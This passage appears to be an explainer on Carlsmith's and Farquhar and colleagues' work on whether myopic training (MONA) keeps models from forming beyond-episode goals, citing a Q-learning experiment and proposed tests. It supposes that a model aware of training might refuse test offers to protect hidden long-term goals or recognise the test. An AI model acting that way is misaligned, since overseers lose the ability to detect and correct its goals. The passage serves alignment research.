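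Training designed to ignore later rewards can also produce agents that act to increase them. In an experiment by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith describes, an agent could take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers treated each day as a separate episode. A standard policy-gradient method, the kind Farquhar and colleagues used for their language models, learned to take the point. But some agents trained with Q-learning chose to give almost 90% of the time, even though the method ignored later days' rewards. Q-learning averages the rewards that have followed each action, and an agent that usually gives has also usually received 10 points from the day before, so giving appeared to lead to higher rewards.

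There are good reasons to doubt that long-term goals would survive such training. Nothing in it directly favours them, and it penalises them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. For example, a model gets a low score if it has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve it. Designers can also test for these goals by offering the model a chance to give up reward now for more of what it wants later, and penalising it if it accepts. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with long-term goals might refuse the offer in order to protect them. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* is less optimistic about models that care about reward itself, because wanting reward now and wanting it later are such similar motives that a model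 could easily drift from one to the other.

Much of the disagreement is about what a model learns from the overseer's approval. Carlsmith points out that if an overseer could predict an action's consequences perfectly, training on the predictions would be the same as training on the consequences. The training horizon would then be as long as the overseer's foresight, however the designer defined an episode. Farquhar and colleagues can reply that a real overseer approves only of plans that make sense to people, so a model gains nothing in training from a long-term strategy that nobody understands. This is an advantage over ordinary training even if the model forms long-term goals. But they accept that MONA removes only the incentive that training provides, and that a model that picked up aims elsewhere might still pursue them.

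The experiments don't settle this, because the language-model tasks had only two steps and didn't test what the models would do with a longer future. An experimenter could train a model with MONA on approval for long-term results, then offer it a much better result after the episode in exchange for giving up approval on the present step. A model that took the offer would have a goal that reached beyond its training. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the model might care only about the present step or might have recognised the test.
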